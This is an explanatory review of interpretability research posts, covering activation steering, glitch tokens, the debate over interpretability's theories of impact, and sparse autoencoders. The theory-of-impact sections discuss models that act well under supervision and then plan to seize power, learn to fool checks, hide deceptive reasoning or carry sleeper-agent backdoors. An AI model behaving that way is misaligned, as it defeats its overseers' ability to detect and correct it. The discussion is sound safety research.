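3. They ran the model on "I hate you because" and added this steering vector to the residual stream at the start of the prompt, again just before layer 6. The later layers then ran as usual.

The model continued with "you're a coward" without steering and "you're a wonderful person" with it. The examples in the post are the best of three attempts. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly, even at twice the strength. A commenter suggested that all activations probably share a large constant part, which the subtraction cancels.

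Several checks suggested that the vectors carried meaning. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at a strength of 10, where it was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. A random vector the same size as the steering vector at a strength of 1 made little difference to the text. Steering also did more than add an extra word to the prompt. When the researchers added the raw embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, the replies were no angrier, so the earlier layers must have contributed much of the vector's effect.

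The researchers tested whether steering damaged the model by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. They had GPT-4 write one summary of trends in the wedding industry and another about shipping, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector. Adding the vector at layers 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences and didn't change it on the shipping sentences. Adding it before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. At layer 16, strengths above 3 also began to do damage, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their more striking demonstrations had probably made the model worse. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each text also lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences, but it raised perplexity on the shipping sentences.

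The team spent about an hour trying to make the model speak French and failed. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English sentences in which "appelle" was a mare. A reader later reported success with a vector built from sentences that began in English and switched to French at different points, so the first failure may have come from the choice of prompts. The team's vectors could make a topic or tone more likely but could not give the model a conditional instruction. When the team tried to make it follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, it produced incoherent text.

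### The dispute over novelty

One early commenter called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, then decided two weeks later that training on human feedback was more impressive. Others asked how much of it was new. Dan H said the post gave too little space to related research, especially task arithmetic. In that method, researchers finetune a model on a task, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and add or subtract the difference to strengthen or weaken the model's ability at that task. A second commenter also found it hard to tell the post's method from task arithmetic, and criticised LessWrong for leaving Dan H to raise the point alone.

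Turner replied that the methods were very different. Task arithmetic requires finetuning and changes the weights, while activation addition needs only a few runs of the model and leaves the weights unchanged. The post had already said that others had steered language models with activation vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors. The second commenter accepted that this comparison had received too much attention but maintained that most readers would not realise how much similar work existed. Turner thanked them and said the criticism would improve the planned paper.

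The narrow claim of novelty therefore held up. Dan H had also asked whether the method, which took less compute than finetuning, gave worse results. The post did not compare the two, and the Review did not settle the question. One reviewer wrote a short review praising the post's clear examples and crediting it with influencing, directly or indirectly, much of the later work on steering.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning

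AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared steering with prompting and finetuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It tested whether each method could bring a given concept into a model's replies while keeping them fluent and relevant to the request. Prompting did best, finetuning came next, and simple steering vectors were far behind. Vectors made by subtracting average activations did much better at detecting concepts than at steering. GPT-2-XL follows instructions poorly, so the 2023 post had compared steering with a very weak form of prompting, a single word placed before the text.

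Turner and his colleagues did not expect steering to replace training, since a vector can only activate something the network has already learned. They valued steering because it was quick, allowed vectors to be combined, and left the weights unchanged, so earlier findings about those weights might still apply. Steering is also still useful for testing interpretability claims, as in Feucht and colleagues' work on arithmetic.

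### Tokens without a learned meaning

Steering and probing depend on training having given the activations a meaning. *SolidGoldMagikarp*, by Jessica Rumbelow (now Jessica Cooper) and Matthew Watkins, is about tokens for which this barely happened. While developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output, they sorted token embeddings into clusters and repeatedly found the same strange tokens near the centres of different clusters. Many of these tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", lay close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

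In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins described a previously undocumented failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these tokens, the models often could not. One token reliably led the model to insult Watkins. A reader who asked for a repetition of "SolidGoldMagikarp" got "disperse", and another reply spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Many of the tokens also produced different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so should give the same reply every time.

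The cause lay in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary before they train the model, giving frequent strings their own tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" got one because it was the username of a prolific poster on a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. But the string appeared rarely or never in the text used to train the model, so the token's embedding stayed close to its random starting value, and later layers never learned to use it.

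A reviewer in the 2023 Review valued the post for showing how alien language models can look when given unfamiliar inputs. Models are easy to mistake for something human in ordinary conversation, but a person who sees an unknown symbol does not start spouting insults or nonsense. The reviewer conceded that this comparison might be unfair, since a person can break a symbol into lines and dots while a model receives a token whole. They also said the behaviour is unsurprising once the mechanism is known, but warned against hindsight bias because nobody had predicted it. They connected this to AI risk, much of which comes from how systems behave in situations unlike their training. The tokens are good evidence that such behaviour can be bizarre, but not that models have hidden goals, since an untrained embedding explains the behaviour.

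According to the same reviewer, newer models have lost most or all of the original tokens. The problem can return whenever developers build a tokenizer on different text from the model's training text. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched the weights of many open models for tokens with barely trained embeddings and found that they were common. Developers can run the same check before release and either remove the tokens or train the model on them.

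## The case against interpretability, and the sparse-feature papers that missed selection

The posts covered so far mostly leave open how explaining or changing parts of a network would make AI safer. LessWrong members call an argument on that point a theory of impact. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19. Charbel-Raphaël replied with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the sceptical post that voters selected in the 2023 Review.

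### Nanda's list

Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours from arguments he had heard. Some are about helping research, since researchers who can see why a model gave a bad answer learn more than they would from the answer alone. Others are about checking a finished model for deception before deployment. Several are social. Companies that can inspect each other's systems have more reason to trust each other, and a clear example of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics that the field should slow down. Nanda also included "microscope AI", the idea of training a system, studying what it has learned, and using that knowledge without deploying the system.

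A small discussion group rated the arguments, putting help for alignment research first, auditing for deception second, and trust between developers last. The main disagreement was over whether to use interpretability tools during training. Nanda preferred to save them for auditing, because training against a tool might teach the model to fool it. He reasoned that a model otherwise gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even one that deceives perfectly in its outputs might be easy to catch. Others thought a model could learn to avoid deceptive thoughts until it needed them. They wanted to use the tools during training because this might steer the model away from deception before it became good at it.

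### Charbel-Raphaël's objections

Charbel-Raphaël taught AI safety courses and thought he had sent too many students into interpretability. His broadest claim is that another method probably works better for almost any safety goal. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would far more likely have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone. He also doubted that interpretability could predict what future systems will do. Researchers saw grokking in test results first and explained it afterwards. Tests during training also showed models suddenly learning to copy repeated text, and researchers connected this to induction heads only after that.

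Charbel-Raphaël took deception to be the field's main motivation. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Charbel-Raphaël thought that only the top two levels would help against deceptive models and that the field had reached the second level. There might also be nothing to find, because a model could behave well as a good general policy under supervision and start planning to seize power only when it had the chance. Hubinger compared this to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plans for what to do in a jungle.

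Charbel-Raphaël was most confident in his objection to enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that detects guns. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, might consist of features for the date, the location and what the user needs. Each is harmless, and removing them would make the model less useful. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network, such as instructions the model looks up and follows.

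He thought full reverse engineering was no better. A readable program that could do everything GPT-4 does would be a dangerous advance, since people could improve it. Researchers were also far from writing one, as Redwood's trouble with induction heads had shown.

He also thought interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control, making AI companies' other work look responsible, and helping to build stronger models. As an example of the last, he gave a technique for faster inference that closely resembles the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. Finally, he thought too many people were going into the field. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. The person who ran that round replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills and that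 safety research was not their main purpose.

He wanted more people to work on governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep models reasoning in plain English that people can monitor. He made a partial exception for Wentworth's idea of retargeting an AI's search, which he called promising because it does not require understanding the whole model.

### The replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the most upvoted reply under the post. He objected to asking for a theory of impact at all. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and he thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument would justify almost any research. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing the field, so his argument supports doing interpretability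 research but doesn't settle how much of it to do.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more practical defence of interpretability, as a bet on new abilities that other safety methods could use. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might be able to check what the other was "thinking about" as well as what it said. He also argued that two of the post's objections, if they count against interpretability, count against most alignment research, because any method for building aligned models might help build stronger ones, and a model trained against any check might learn to fool it. Shah thought the post's title should have reflected this. Charbel-Raphaël accepted much of this criticism. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, but had chosen interpretability as a narrower target.

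Hubinger replied that the post had quoted his doubts about catching deception with interpretability but left out his view that the alternatives were even harder. He was sceptical of monitoring a model's written reasoning, since a deceptive model need not write down its deception legibly. This weakens the post's main comparison, because a method with poor prospects may still be the best one available.

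Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, was largely sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. When researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, the result usually performed worse than a far smaller model, even though they had picked the parts that were easiest to explain. He saw a clearer use for methods that study a model at a higher level without needing a complete account of it.

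### Charbel-Raphaël's self-review

For the 2023 Review, Charbel-Raphaël went through his post claim by claim and gave each a rough probability of being right. He was still very happy to have written it but said some of its claims were now incorrect. He thought he had probably been wrong about the harm from interpretability, since it had not done much to make models stronger. He also thought his claim that auditing for deception was "out of reach" was now a little too strong, though the first major demonstrations of deception had come from prompting and behavioural tests.

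Sparse autoencoders had surprised him, because friends of his had tried the idea without success. He now thought enumerative safety could conceivably work. But a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's ordinary behaviour would probably miss a hidden backdoor, because the backdoor's features would never activate. Representation engineering, which reads and changes high-level concepts in a model's activations, also made him more hopeful. He was impressed that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

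He stood by his advice on priorities. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods on a realistic task other than explaining models. He thought governance work, capability tests and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour had done more for safety since 2023, and he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue such work.

Nanda reviewed his own list for the 2022 Review and largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He thought it was better to keep many theories of impact in mind than to plan backwards from a single fragile one.

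### Superposition

One of Charbel-Raphaël's objections to enumerative safety was that nobody could check a model neuron by neuron. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation they called superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

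They demonstrated this in a network that squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*
*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The weights *W* compress the features, their transpose expands them again, and *b* is a learned constant for each feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on more important features counting more. Without the ReLU, storing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers the loss.

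The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both with *W* = [1, −1]. With *b* = 0, the stored number is then *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network recovers ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second:

| True values | Stored number *h* | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
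| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

Recovery fails only when both features are present. Suppose they are equally important and each is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, independently of the other. The average loss from sharing is *p*²/3. If the network instead drops the second feature and always guesses its average value, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. For *p* = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with dropping. Sharing has the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7, so it is worthwhile when the features are sparse enough.

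In larger versions, the features formed regular shapes. Five equally important sparse features in two dimensions formed a pentagon, and other sets formed triangles or tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in a trained network, but they said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

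A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition in a network that researchers have already trained. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *fᵢ*, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *dᵢ* and adds up the results:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · (*h* − *b*) + *cᵢ*)
*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Training adjusts the encoder weights *eᵢ*, the directions *dᵢ*, and the constants *b* and *cᵢ* to minimise

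|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. In the two-feature example, an SAE could learn the directions 1 and −1. It could then rebuild *h* = −0.6 from strengths of 0 and 0.6, or from 1 and 1.6, and the penalty favours the first pair because its sum is smaller. But in the last row of the table, where *h* is 0.2, the SAE cannot detect that both features were present.

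Sharkey, Millidge and Braun tried this at the AI safety company Conjecture in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activations from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. An SAE could have reconstructed these activations well using the wrong directions. They were slightly surprised that it found nearly all the right ones as long as the penalty was in a suitable range, even when it had several times as many features as it needed.

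Their results on a language model with 31 million parameters were much weaker. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes learned quite different features, so the researchers could not tell whether they had found the ones the model used. They published anyway so that others could build on the method. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic was among those who replicated the result on artificial data, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023).

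### Towards Monosemanticity

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis covers an SAE with 4,096 features, 168 of which never activated on 100 million examples.

One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and setting it to a high value made the model produce Arabic. No single neuron behaved this way. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature.

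The researchers had chosen that feature because it was easy to test, so they also checked how understandable the others were. One of them scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model read a description of each feature or neuron and guessed which tokens it made more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

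When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the neurons had provided. With the largest SAE, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading these figures as the share of the model they had explained, because some features may still have mixed meanings when weakly active, and each further gain in loss probably takes many more features than the last.

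### Reviews of the SAE posts, and possible reasons for their places

One of the interim report's authors reviewed it for the 2022 Review. He estimated that the report had brought forward Anthropic's line of research on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months, which he considered a win. He regretted publishing a very tentative estimate that the small language model had over 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously. He also wrote that SAEs probably split the model's concepts too finely and do not show how features interact.

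The sparsity penalty also makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. A reader illustrated this with an SAE that has to reproduce the number 2. If its loss is the squared error plus the size of its output, the loss is lowest when the output is 1.5. Another reviewer had mistaken the interim report for a reproduction of Anthropic's work, and was more impressed after learning that the report came first.

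A mechanistic interpretability researcher reviewed *Towards Monosemanticity* for the 2023 Review. They called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one of the field's most important developments of the previous year or so and gave the paper much of the credit. They said it provided evidence that the method worked, gave practical advice on training, and shaped their own research. They had complaints about the paper and doubts about SAEs, but expected that whatever eventually worked would at least vaguely resemble one.

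It is unclear why such influential work missed the top 50. Both Anthropic papers appeared on LessWrong as short link posts, and voters may have judged only the link posts or felt no need to reward them. Burns's post, which was selected, also accompanied a paper but added its own discussion. The subject may also have mattered, since few voters specialise in interpretability, while the sceptical post addressed a question that anyone interested in AI risk could have a view on. Doubts about SAEs were already circulating by the 2023 Review, but the best-known negative results came out after the vote.

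### The later record of SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training, and one built on a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But the SAE-based detectors did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also took little compute. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The team included Nanda and Shah. Shah had argued in his reply to Charbel-Raphaël that practical tasks keep interpretability researchers honest.

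*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar result on a wider range of probing tasks. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly misled them at first, and that the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a good simple alternative.

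One researcher responded to DeepMind's results by arguing that such failures also count against other interpretability methods. If a simple method does as well as an SAE on a task, the SAE's earlier success there was less impressive than it looked, and tasks on which any interpretability method has an advantage must be rarer than people thought. For example, researchers had used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Ordinary text search did well in an exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective.

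These two cases support Charbel-Raphaël's claim that other methods usually do better, because neither alternative uses the model's internals. DeepMind's result supports it less, because linear probes read a model's activations just as SAEs do. That result favours one way of using a model's internals over another.

Like the interim report, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs it tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The interim report's near-complete recovery therefore does not hold for artificial data in general, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found what the model uses.

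Laboratories still work on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents preliminary work on a variant that averages over a turn of conversation. Some researchers now favour "pragmatic interpretability", which gives up the goal of full reverse engineering and measures progress on tasks relevant to safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this favours whatever beats simple methods on a benchmark, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. Its example is NLAs, a newer method that describes activations in words. The descriptions can be made up, and researchers cannot trace them to particular parts of the activation.
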